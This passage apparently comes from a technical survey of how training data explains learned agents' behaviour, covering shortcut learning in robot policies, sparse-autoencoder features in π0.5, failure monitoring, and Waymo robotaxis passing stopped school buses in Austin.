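One can also give up on naming experiences and record what kinds of reward shaped the agent. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train additional models, called *influence predictors*, alongside the agent. Each covers one source of reward, such as a goal or a staircase the agent might fall down. It learns from the agent's own experience using nearly the same rule as Q-learning:

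U(s, a) = |r| + γ max U(s′, a′),

where r includes only rewards from that source. Because the rule ignores the sign of the reward, the staircase predictor gives high values to places from which the agent could soon reach the stairs. It measures how close the danger is, which need not be how likely the agent is to fall.

When a user asks why the agent went down instead of up, the program simulates both routes and compares the average influence of each source along them. A template turns the result into a sentence such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer." Here "fear" means only that the staircase predictor's average output is higher along the upward route, but the user can still act on the explanation, for example by blocking off the stairs.

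In one study, 81 participants saw a grid world and predicted which way the agent would go. Of those who received these explanations, 85.7 per cent got both scored predictions right, compared with 66.7 per cent of those who saw the agent's expected rewards and 55 per cent of those who saw no explanation. Only the difference between receiving these explanations and seeing no explanation was statistically significant. Participants also rated the explanations as more understandable, complete and satisfying than a heatmap of the agent's values.

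The predictors do not control the agent, so their explanations of its choices can be wrong. In the grid world, their combined outputs matched the agent's choice 72 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent in places where at least one influence was fairly strong. Alabdulkarim and colleagues argue that accuracy is therefore highest where decisions matter most, but in less critical places a user may still get a plausible reason for an action the predictors would not have chosen.

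Unlike exact replay, influence predictors work with neural networks and need no permanent log. But they have to learn while the agent trains, so an engineer cannot recover the same information from a finished agent without its data. They also merge every encounter with the stairs into one set of values. If the agent avoids a harmless staircase because a faulty sensor once reported a fall, the predictor can show that stairs are the reason, but an engineer would need the log to find the false report.

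## Generalist robots that ignore their instructions

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, instructed three policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead carried out the task "pick up the coke". The policies had been trained on Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings from many laboratories. It included both tasks, but the spoon task came from a dataset called Bridge, while the Coke task appeared only in another, called RT-1. No single recording of someone picking up a can explains the three policies' behavior in the way that a single accident in the log could explain the driving agent's left turn, so Xing and colleagues looked for the reason in the structure of the whole collection.

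### Sixty datasets in one

In *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, with over a million recorded runs on 22 types of robot. To train one policy on many of these datasets, they took one camera view from each and converted each action to seven numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening. They scaled the numbers separately for each dataset and did not align the coordinate frames, so the same seven numbers can move two robots quite differently.

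A policy trained on this mixture therefore has to recognise from the image which robot it is controlling. The look of the laboratory helps it do this, and a policy that learns to recognise a laboratory can easily also learn which tasks that laboratory recorded.

Xing and colleagues examined 27 of the datasets, a selection on which several generalist policies have trained. They used pretrained networks to turn the first image of each run into a list of numbers, scaled every list to length 1, and computed

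diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t‖f − g‖²)

over pairs of images f and g from the same dataset. With t = 20, a dataset whose images all lie 0.2 apart scores about 2, and one whose images lie 0.5 apart scores about 150. *Disparity* uses the same formula, but f and g come from different datasets.

The robot datasets were much less diverse than image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, a recent dataset intended to be more varied, was several orders of magnitude less diverse. The result for disparity depends on t. A small t gives weight to loose resemblances, which made the robot datasets more alike than the image collections, since most of them show a tabletop indoors. The robot datasets were further apart than the image collections when t was large and only close matches counted. Each robot dataset is a tight cluster with little around it, a pattern Xing and colleagues call *fragmentation*.

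The instructions hardly overlapped either. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one dataset. Some datasets were also fragmented internally. In one from Berkeley, people's activity in the laboratory changed the background around the times the task changed, so the background indicated the task.

### How much a viewpoint reveals

Xing and colleagues define a shortcut by dividing the factors behind an observation x into those that determine the right action y, such as the instruction and the object's position, and those that do not, such as the viewpoint or wall colour. They call the first group u and the second v, so the right action satisfies p(y | u, v) = p(y | u). A policy π has learned a shortcut if π(y | x) ≠ π(y | u), so its behaviour depends on v even when u stays the same. Training can produce this dependence when u and v are correlated in the data.

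Suppose a collection consists of two equally large datasets that share no tasks or viewpoints, and u and v are independent within each. The *entropy* H of a factor measures its variety in bits, so a factor with 2 equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit and one with 16 has 4. *Mutual information* is the number of bits you learn about one factor from knowing the other. Dividing it by the average of the two entropies gives a normalised version between 0 and 1.

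Across the whole collection, the entropy of u is the average of its entropies in the two datasets, plus 1 bit for which dataset a recording belongs to. The same is true of v. The two factors share exactly that 1 bit, because the viewpoint reveals the dataset but nothing further about the task. If C is the sum of the four entropies, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂), the normalised mutual information is

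2 × 1 / (C/2 + 2) = 4 / (C + 4).

| Equally likely values of each factor in each dataset | C | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 |
| 2 | 4 bits | 0.5 |
| 16 | 16 bits | 0.2 |

More variety within each dataset weakens the misleading link, but only relative to everything else the policy has to learn. The shared information remains 1 bit however large C becomes. With one task per dataset, the viewpoint identifies the task, and with 16 it still narrows 32 possible tasks to 16. The policy needs the instruction to choose among those 16, but no demonstration from this viewpoint shows one of the other dataset's tasks. The request for the spoon may have paired a task and a viewpoint that never appeared together in training, if the simulated scene resembled the RT-1 recordings.

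Overlap between the datasets reduces the information that viewpoint and object share. Suppose each of two datasets has its own viewpoint and its own object, so that viewpoint and object share one bit. If someone adds the same third object to both datasets until it makes up half of each, the shared information falls to half a bit and the normalised value falls from 1 to 0.4.

Xing and colleagues also derive an upper bound that drops to 0 when the two datasets have all their values in common, but this holds only if the values are equally frequent in both. For example, both datasets might contain objects A and B and both cameras, but object A and the left camera might each appear in nine tenths of the first dataset and one tenth of the second. The normalised mutual information of the combined data is then 0.32, even if object and camera are independent within each dataset. Sharing a few examples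 between laboratories is therefore less effective than the bound suggests.

Xing and colleagues suggest that a policy may rely on the viewpoint, even when the instruction is a better guide, because networks learn from large differences first. In a linear model that starts with all weights at zero, doubling the distance between the two datasets' images doubles the visual cue's initial influence. In Open X-Embodiment, the images from different datasets are far apart, while the instructions are fairly close together. The mechanism is plausible, though real policies are not linear.

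### Swapping the cameras

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated LIBERO tasks in which an arm puts a bowl on a plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts, and the instruction names that place. They showed one set of tasks only from one range of camera angles and a second set only from another, with 200 demonstrations per task. After training, they swapped the angles. A policy that had learned to associate the camera angle with the task would reach for the wrong place.

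Xing and colleagues trained a diffusion policy without language input, a small vision-language-action model called MiniVLA, and π0, which already had extensive robot training. When each range of angles was narrow or the two ranges were far apart, the policies relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded. With wider or closer ranges, all three began to succeed. The shortcut faded first, so at one stage a policy no longer followed the camera but could not yet do the task. More bowl positions per set also helped the two models that received instructions, but not the diffusion policy. The researchers chose the ranges to capture this transition, so the experiments do not show how much variety an ordinary dataset needs.

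Extra variety can even be harmful. When the number of viewpoints rose from 2 to 10 but each task had its own, so that the viewpoint alone identified the task, MiniVLA's success with unfamiliar pairings fell to zero.

They repeated the test with π0 on a real arm. They trained it on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of doing the same with a snack bag, all filmed by the right. Both bags were on the table every time. In the test, they paired each instruction with the other camera. People watched the videos and scored each trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous movement and 0 for an attempt to follow the instruction.

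| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images of each scene from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

With ten trials per condition, 20 and 75 per cent presumably mean 4 and 15 successes out of 20, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Adding the third object also added demonstrations, so part of the gain could come from the extra data. However, the generated images also helped, and they required no new recordings.

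Another form of augmentation swaps objects between scenes. Xing and colleagues recorded a banana only from the left camera on a yellow tablecloth and a watermelon only from the right camera on a bare table. They then used software to cut out each fruit and paste it into the other's scenes. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25. In a simulated version with scenes modelled on Bridge and RT-1, which is the experiment closest to the Coke can, it fell only from 1.0 to 0.68. Xing and colleagues did not use success rates to judge this form of augmentation because the pasting was fairly crude.

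### Forty correct demonstrations

The arm's mistake with the two bags needs a dataset explanation because all 40 demonstrations were correct. If an engineer deleted 19 of the 20 left-camera recordings, the remaining one would still pair the left camera with the tissue bag. Adding recordings that broke the pattern helped, so the relevant counterfactual is about data that nobody had collected. Deletion worked in the Bookshelf task because that dataset already contained exceptions to its misleading pattern.

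The misleading pattern may not exist in any single laboratory's data. If a laboratory uses only one camera position, the viewpoint predicts nothing about the task there. It becomes predictive when someone adds a second laboratory's recordings with a different camera and different tasks. The pattern then results from pooling the datasets without making them overlap, so an origin explanation that traced the Coke can to the people who recorded it would identify people who had done nothing wrong.

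### The brake light on the dashboard

Correlations can mislead a cloned policy even when all the data come from one careful expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a car whose camera can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light and the braking go together in the recordings, so the policy can learn to brake when the light is on. When a pedestrian then steps into the road, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, so the car drives on. If an engineer covers the dashboard in the recordings, the same network learns to brake for the pedestrian instead.

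de Haan and colleagues called this *causal misidentification*, since the policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause. They reproduced it by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs in several games and control tasks. In Pong, the policy with this extra information predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. They also cite driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in which a policy that received the car's past path predicted the expert better than one without it. It drove little more than half as far, however, and had nearly twice as many collisions. Low error on held-out demonstrations is therefore no evidence against a shortcut, because the held-out data contain the same correlation.

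Unlike the camera angle, the brake light will be linked to braking in every competent driver's data, so recording more drivers doesn't help. de Haan and colleagues proposed intervening by switching the light on or off independently to see whether the expert brakes. They trained one network that could act on any of the 2ⁿ subsets of a policy's n inputs. To find the right subset, they either asked an expert about situations where the subsets led to different actions, or ran the policy with different subsets and compared the rewards.

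Later work made the search easier. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addressed the common case where a policy repeats its previous action, without new interaction with the environment. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) intervened only on the starting conditions and used the results to mask confusing inputs, without further queries to an expert. It worked on two small control problems, which are much simpler than handling a table full of objects.

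### The same data, different habits

A correlation in the data makes a shortcut available, but a policy may not take it. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) shows formally why the temptation is strong. If a is the action, ℓ the instruction and o the image, then

I(a; ℓ | o) ≤ H(ℓ | o).

The left side measures how much the instruction helps predict the action once the image is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is, given the image. If each scene appears with only one task, the right side is zero and using the instruction cannot improve the policy's fit to the demonstrations. *LangForce* (2026) reports a case close to this limit. On 24 simulated tasks, a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials, compared with 47.8 per cent for one trained with them. This shows that the instructions were nearly redundant for those tasks, but not that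 the model trained with them ignored them.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested the inference from data to behaviour more directly. They trained several models on the same LIBERO demonstrations of two tasks, each with its own viewpoint, then swapped the viewpoints:

| Model | Attempted the task that went with the viewpoint | Succeeded at the instructed task |
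|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% |

SmolVLA, which is much smaller than π0, never followed the viewpoint, though it still usually failed. The dataset alone therefore does not determine whether a policy learns the shortcut.

Earlier training data may explain part of the difference. In another simulator, Gerigk and colleagues tied the task to the colour of the background. SmolVLA again never followed the cue, but a version whose action-producing part had received no earlier robot training followed it every time. Both versions were trained on the same 400 demonstrations. An engineer who examined only these would find the correlation but miss the reason one version resisted it. On a real robot, however, SmolVLA followed the cue in 27.5 per cent of the swapped trials when both the colour of the cup and a towel in the background had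 been paired with the task.

Gerigk and colleagues also removed the shortcut without changing the demonstrations. During training, they added a small classifier that predicted the task from the image features, and adjusted the visual part of the network to make that prediction harder. This reduced π0's shortcut rate on the LIBERO test from 99 per cent to 0 and raised its success rate from 0 to 48 per cent. The method was less reliable for π0.5, where one of three training runs kept the shortcut. After training, a new classifier could still predict the task from the image features, so the cue remained in the network but no longer controlled the arm.

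To find out whether a policy uses a cue, an engineer has to change the cue and keep everything else the same, as in the camera swap. For a single action, that means restoring the moment before it and changing only the background or the viewpoint. Testing whether the correlation in the data caused the reliance requires retraining on data without it. Xing and colleagues ran both tests for π0 and the two bags. But they acknowledge that they have not identified which correlations policies trained on all of Open X-Embodiment exploit, so fragmentation is a likely but unproven explanation for the Coke can.

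### Following the scene or remembering the place

Another test is to keep the scene and change the instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) first removed the instruction. π0.5 still completed 51.7 per cent of the standard LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.9 per cent with instructions. In the group of tasks that all share one scene, it completed only 10.2 per cent without instructions. However, a policy without an instruction still has to act, and the scene's usual task is a sensible default.

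Fang and colleagues found stronger evidence when they asked π0.5 for a task that was possible in a scene but was not the usual one there. It completed the requested task in 13.2 per cent of trials and the usual task in 60.9 per cent. In one group of tests, they removed the object needed for the usual task, and the average success of three models on the requested tasks doubled from 20 to 40 per cent. The models had some of the necessary skill, but the familiar object had been leading them to do the usual task instead.

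Not every arm that goes to the wrong place is ignoring its instruction. Zhou and colleagues had found that arms often return to an object's old location after someone moves it, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, distinguish two shortcuts that could cause this. An arm may do what was usual in the scene, or it may go to the place where the named object stood during training. Moving the object cannot separate the two, but asking for a different object can:

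| Test | Policy follows the scene | Policy remembers the named object's place | Policy locates the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object moved, same instruction | Old location | Old location | New location |
| Same scene, different object requested | Location of the scene's usual task | Place where the requested object stood in training | Requested object's present location |

In the second test, SmolVLA and two other models followed the scene. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to where the requested object used to be. In the experiment by Gerigk and colleagues, SmolVLA had resisted the viewpoint, while π0 had followed it almost every time, so neither model is prone or immune to visual shortcuts in general. Which shortcut a policy learns depends on the combination of model, data and cue.

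The formula 4/(C + 4) also doesn't account for remembered places. In the LIBERO experiments, Xing and colleagues counted the instruction and the object's position together as the relevant factor u. If the butter is always in the same spot, a policy can learn to go there whenever it receives the word "butter". This misleading correlation is between two parts of u, so the mutual information between u and v does not measure it.

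Zhang and colleagues blocked connections inside π0.5 to find out whether it could still locate a moved object. The instruction reaches the action-producing part of the network by two routes. It can first combine with the image, which lets the network find the named object, or it can go there directly. Without blocking, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the direct route blocked, the arm still reached objects in their usual places in 199 of 200 trials. The network was using the object's real position, but the remembered position usually had more influence on where the arm went.

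Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the first route's effect on the movement and subtracted the second's, without retraining the network. On one set of tasks with moved objects, the success rate rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent, while on the standard tasks it fell only from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. The correction worked for soup and butter but not for barbecue sauce. The network's attention barely favoured the sauce when the instruction named it, so there was no useful signal to strengthen. Someone watching the arm return to the sauce's old place would have had no reason to suspect that this failure had a different cause from the others.

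## Linking a robot's recovery behaviour to data through its internal features

Activity inside a network, such as the weak attention behind π0.5's failure with the sauce, can also guide a search of the training data. If a pattern appears in the network whenever the robot behaves in a certain way, an engineer can run the demonstrations through the network, find the moments that produce the same pattern, and retrain the policy without them. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes such a search for the data from which π0.5 learns to recover from a missed grasp.

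### From activations to features

When π0.5 processes an observation, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every *token*, such as an image patch or a piece of the instruction. A single number in the list seldom has a meaning a person could name. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to superposition, meaning that the network represents more quantities than the list has entries, so each entry mixes parts of several.

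A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that tries to undo the mixing. It approximates each activation x by a sum

x̂ = Σ zᵢdᵢ,

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction in the space of activations and zᵢ is its weight at this moment. There are usually more directions than entries in x, but only a few weights may differ from zero at once. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² and either penalises large weights or keeps only the k largest. It uses no labels. Each direction is a *feature*, and people can look through recordings to see what the moments that activate it have in common.

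In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues report that some features respond to specific recorded episodes, while others respond to motions and objects. They found that fine-tuning on small datasets amplifies memorisation, while larger datasets promote general features. The number of features that look memorised may also depend on the method. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann's team averaged the activations of a whole frame before fitting the autoencoder, and classed at most a tenth of the features as general. Ahmed's team kept every token separate and found many features that keep their meaning in unfamiliar episodes.

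A single direction can only be more or less active, which is a poor fit for something like the position of a gripper. If the activation traces a helix as the gripper moves, a sparse autoencoder covers the curve with several features, each active on one stretch, and nothing in the autoencoder indicates that they belong together. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, proposed *block-sparse featurizers*, which group the directions into blocks:

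x̂ = Σ z_g D_g.

In the main robot experiments, z_g holds three numbers and D_g holds the three matching directions. The featurizer keeps or drops each block as a whole, based on the length of its code z_g. If one block has the code (3, 0, 4) and another has (1, 2, 2), their lengths are 5 and 3, so a featurizer that can keep only one block keeps all three numbers from the first. The length measures how strongly the feature is present. The position of the code within the block can show which variant is present, such as how far the gripper is open.

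Fel and colleagues tested the idea on artificial activations built by adding up known shapes such as circles and spheres. Their featurizers recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This test favours blocks, because the data have exactly the structure that blocks assume.

In a more informative experiment on a real robot, researchers told MolmoAct2, another vision-language-action model, to put one object in a basket, but inside the network they replaced the features of that object's name with those of a different object. The arm delivered the substitute in 56 of 60 trials with three-dimensional features and in 45 of 60 with ordinary ones. However, in a test that altered where the network saw the objects, the ordinary features transferred better to new cases, though it took more of them.

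### Searching DROID for failed grasps

The recovery feature, F1515, is a three-dimensional block in layer nine of π0.5. To find it, the researchers labelled 106 moments from their own robot's attempts at a pick-and-place task. The robot was recovering from a failed grasp in 81 of them and had grasped successfully in the other 25. F1515 was active in 56 of the recovery moments and in none of the successful grasps.

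They then ran DROID, a collection of 74,604 recorded episodes, through the network. At each moment they added up the length of F1515's code over all image and text tokens. A moment counted if the total was at least 150 and the block was active on at least 50 tokens. They defined a recovery event as at least two such moments in a row, ignoring single-frame gaps. The search flagged 4,866 episodes, or 6.5 per cent, and the median event lasted 1.1 seconds.

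The researchers fine-tuned the base version of π0.5 on DROID. The policy learns to predict 16 actions at a time, and whenever a sequence overlapped a flagged moment, they set its loss to zero so that the network learned nothing from those actions. This affected 1.38 per cent of the action data, and the camera images stayed in the dataset. Deleting 6.5 per cent of the episodes instead would also have removed a lot of ordinary behaviour.

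For comparison, they trained further policies with the same number of frames selected in four other ways. The first used TRAK to score each frame by its estimated influence on the labelled recoveries minus its estimated influence on the labelled successes. The second used a nearest-neighbour search to choose frames whose layer-nine activations resembled those of recoveries more than those of successes. The third used difference of means to find the single direction that best separated the recoveries from other moments. The fourth took random stretches of matching length from episodes that F1515 had not flagged.

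### How long the gripper stayed shut

To test recovery, the researchers closed the gripper before the arm could grasp the object and timed how long the policy took to reopen it. Because the policy has no memory, it cannot distinguish this closure from one of its own. The researchers also ran 20 separate pick-and-place trials per policy, without interference, to measure ordinary performance.

| Frames ignored in training | Share that F1515 also selected | Average time to reopen | Success in ordinary trials |
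|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.13 s | 90% |
| Random | 0% | 4.34 s | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours | about 17% | 3.45 s | 100% |
| Difference of means | about 33% | 5.01 s | 65% |
| TRAK | about 4% | 5.74 s | 100% |
| F1515 | 100% | 12.93 s | 100% |

(The shares follow from the overlap scores that the researchers report.)

The reopening times come from the paper's results table, which lists 15 trials. The main text instead gives five trials per method and a rise from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds. The delay therefore grew about fourfold by the table's figures, or more than sevenfold by the text's. The abstract describes the recovery behaviour as removed, but the conclusion describes it as delayed, which fits the measurements better because a robot that reopens its gripper after 13 seconds can still recover. The robot may have learned to recover before it trained on DROID, since the base model had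 earlier training.

Each policy was trained once, with the same random seed. Ignoring random frames lengthened the reopening time by 1.2 seconds, which is a rough estimate of how much the time changes without any targeting. The increase with F1515 was about eight times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though repeated training runs would strengthen the evidence.

The modified policy succeeded in all 20 ordinary trials, which shows that it could still open its gripper, because it has to release the object to finish the task. It took 11.79 seconds on average, compared with 12.13 for the unmodified policy. But this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. Because most grasps succeeded, the trials also don't show how much slow recovery would reduce performance on a harder task.

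TRAK and F1515 selected almost entirely different frames, and the frames from F1515 mattered far more on this test. One possible reason is that scores for single frames are noisy and can miss a habit that many demonstrations share. Another is that the researchers computed TRAK's gradients only for the part of the network that produces actions. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of using TRAK than against influence estimates in general.

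The nearest-neighbour search, which works like a similarity explanation, hardly changed the reopening time. Like the difference of means, it compared activations averaged over all tokens, which may have hidden a pattern that F1515 detects in individual tokens. The researchers did not try ignoring the frames selected by an ordinary one-dimensional feature. Their experiment therefore supports searching the data by internal features but does not show that the feature needs three dimensions.

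### What the retraining leaves open

"Recovery from a failed grasp" is a human interpretation of F1515, based on a small set of moments. "The gripper is closed and the object is still on the table" might describe those moments equally well. The researchers show some of the highest-scoring frames from DROID but don't report how many of the 4,866 flagged episodes contain a real recovery. When the robot was retrained without the flagged moments, it was much slower to reopen its gripper. That result holds under either description because it depends on which moments were removed, not on how they are described.

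If F1515 is active on a demonstration, that doesn't necessarily mean the demonstration created the feature. F1515 was also active on the researchers' test runs, which they recorded from a policy that had already finished training. The feature may even have formed before π0.5 trained on DROID. One test would be to check whether F1515 is weaker in the retrained policy.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, use a more direct test on a language model. They train the model for one step on a single example and measure how much its internal features change. The same test on π0.5 would show whether training on a recorded recovery makes F1515 respond more strongly to missed grasps.

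There is some reason to expect activation to approximate influence. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) also trace language models' behaviour to training data through internal directions. They show that simple scores from *probes*, which detect a concept from the activations, are a first-order approximation to the influence of training examples on that concept. The search through DROID uses a similar score. But such an approximation can fail, so the search results still need to be confirmed by retraining.

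The researchers also did not switch F1515 off while the robot was running, so it is unclear whether the network uses the feature to recover or whether the feature only indicates that a grasp has failed. The data could be responsible for the behaviour in either case. The experiment provides an influence explanation for a group of moments, namely that the robot reopens its gripper promptly largely because of about 1.4 per cent of the action data in its fine-tuning. It does not identify the demonstrations behind any particular recovery.

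### Explaining a failure without the training data

Ahmed and colleagues use internal features to detect and explain failures as they happen. Their method, MIND, fits a sparse autoencoder to a policy's activations and names the features by a fixed rule. The researchers first list concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and in simulation the software labels every frame with them. A feature takes a concept's name if the concept is true at least 90 per cent of the time when the feature is active, the feature is active at least 5 per cent of the time when the concept is true, and the feature is active at least 50 times. The name must then meet the same standard on episodes that were not used to choose it.

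F1515 would meet the first standard on the 106 labelled moments, since all 56 of its activations were recoveries. But the researchers found the feature using their own labelled runs and report no comparable test on new runs.

MIND then learns how the named features behave in successful and failed runs. While the robot works, it computes a weighted sum of their recent activity and raises an alarm if this score stays too high. Because the score is a sum, MIND can calculate exactly how much each feature contributed. Suppose the gripper closes short of a bowl. If the feature for "gripper closing next" was active while the one for "gripper near the bowl" was not, MIND reports that the policy closed the gripper too early. A language model turns the record into a short note.

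The alarm works well in simulation. On π0.5 it caught 99 per cent of failures, with false alarms in 3 per cent of successful runs. A monitor that used the full activations caught 95 per cent, with false alarms in 6 per cent. The explanations are weaker. For OpenVLA, the note named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to the limited list of concepts. The exact calculation also shows only why the alarm went off, which may differ from why the robot failed.

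Even a well-tested name can be misleading about what a feature does. Ahmed and colleagues forced single features to stay strongly active while the robot ran. In OpenVLA, the arm's movement matched the feature's name for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In π0.5, the arm moved the opposite way. Forcing the feature named for movement along +x lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent, even though the name correctly predicted when the feature would be active. F1515 is also a feature of π0.5, so its label alone is weak evidence of how it affects the gripper.

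MIND fits its autoencoder and alarm to recordings of the finished policy's runs, so its explanations do not refer to the policy's training data. "The policy decided to close too early" is an attribute explanation in Sheh and Monteath's sense, because it describes how the finished model handled the present situation. "The gripper reopened because F1515 was active" would be one too. Only the search of DROID connects an explanation based on F1515 to the training data, and the retraining provides the evidence for its causal claim.

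An engineer could extend MIND in the same way by searching the demonstrations for moments when "gripper closing next" is active but "gripper near the bowl" is not, and then retraining the policy without them. This would be harder if the policy failed because a feature did not activate. Searching for moments when the feature is active would not find the cause, so the engineer would have to look for demonstrations in which it should have been active, and there may be none.

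## Waymo's robotaxis and the school buses of Austin

The researchers who retrained π0.5 without certain recordings had the policy, the data and a robot to test. When a robot fails on a public road, usually only its maker has all three. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis in Austin, Texas. Since autumn 2025, these taxis have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children. No investigator has found that the taxis did this because they had been trained on too few examples of school buses, and the public evidence points at least as strongly to other causes.

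### From Atlanta to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that was letting children off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, so other traffic had to stop and wait. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to the children. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

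The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), its lawyers told Waymo that the district had counted 19 violations by the company's cars between the start of the school year and 20 November, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. But Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some or all of the five cars may have been running the old software.

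The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school, but Waymo refused. It announced a recall on 5 December and claimed that the software update had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but they needed no further work because all of them already had the new software.

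### Violations after the update

In December, the district helped Waymo examine the problem. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," he told School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January, the district's count of violations had reached 24.

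The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't impose them, opened its own investigation that month. Waymo's chief safety officer responded that none of the incidents had involved a collision, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported. Another Waymo car passed a bus on 25 March, and the NTSB added that incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

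On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, and that it would investigate their causes (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The query was still open on 20 November, when Waymo announced two more recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for cars that had trouble with police officers directing traffic by hand (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

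The incidents could have become less frequent after the update even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The software that Waymo blamed had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, while NHTSA's count may cover a much longer period afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA treats the total as confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot work out the rates.

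Austin's figures from that winter are too small to show whether the robotaxis improved. At 1.5 violations a week, we would expect 12 in the eight weeks to mid-January, and the count rose by only five. But if three of those weeks were school holidays, the expected number was 7.5, and five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

### A rule against getting in the way

Waymo's engineers identified a cause in October, which the company described in its recall report to the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have features that keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how they predict what other road users intend to do. After this change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority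 vehicle, and drove on to make room. In the November update, Waymo changed the software so that making room no longer takes precedence over waiting for the bus's signals.

A hypothetical planner shows how this could happen to a car that recognises school buses perfectly. Let p be the predicted probability that the car is in the way. The planner assigns a penalty of 10p to waiting and a penalty of 4 to passing a bus with active signals, so the car drives on whenever p is above 0.4.

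| Software | Signals recognised? | p | Cost of waiting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prediction method | Yes | 0.2 | 2 | Waits |
| New prediction method | Yes | 0.6 | 6 | Passes |
| New method, trained on more pictures of school buses | Yes | 0.6 | 6 | Passes |
| New method, with a ban on passing while signals are active | Yes | 0.6 | Ignored | Waits |

The additional pictures improve a part of the system that already worked. Engineers could instead retrain the predictor until p falls below 0.4, but they would have to check that p stays that low in scenes nobody has recorded. The ban works for every value of p and is closer to the remedy Waymo described.

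Training data may still have played a part. Waymo did not state in the recall report whether the new prediction method came from new data, new code or both. If the method used a network trained mainly on city buses, which stop briefly and pull out again, it might predict that a school bus would do the same. That would be a dataset explanation for the high value of p, but it is only a possibility.

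Waymo's account also leaves some violations unexplained. The company linked 12 citations to this fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Some of the difference may be violations that did not lead to a citation. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). If any of those happened before 20 August, the new release did not cause them.

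### The answer from Michigan

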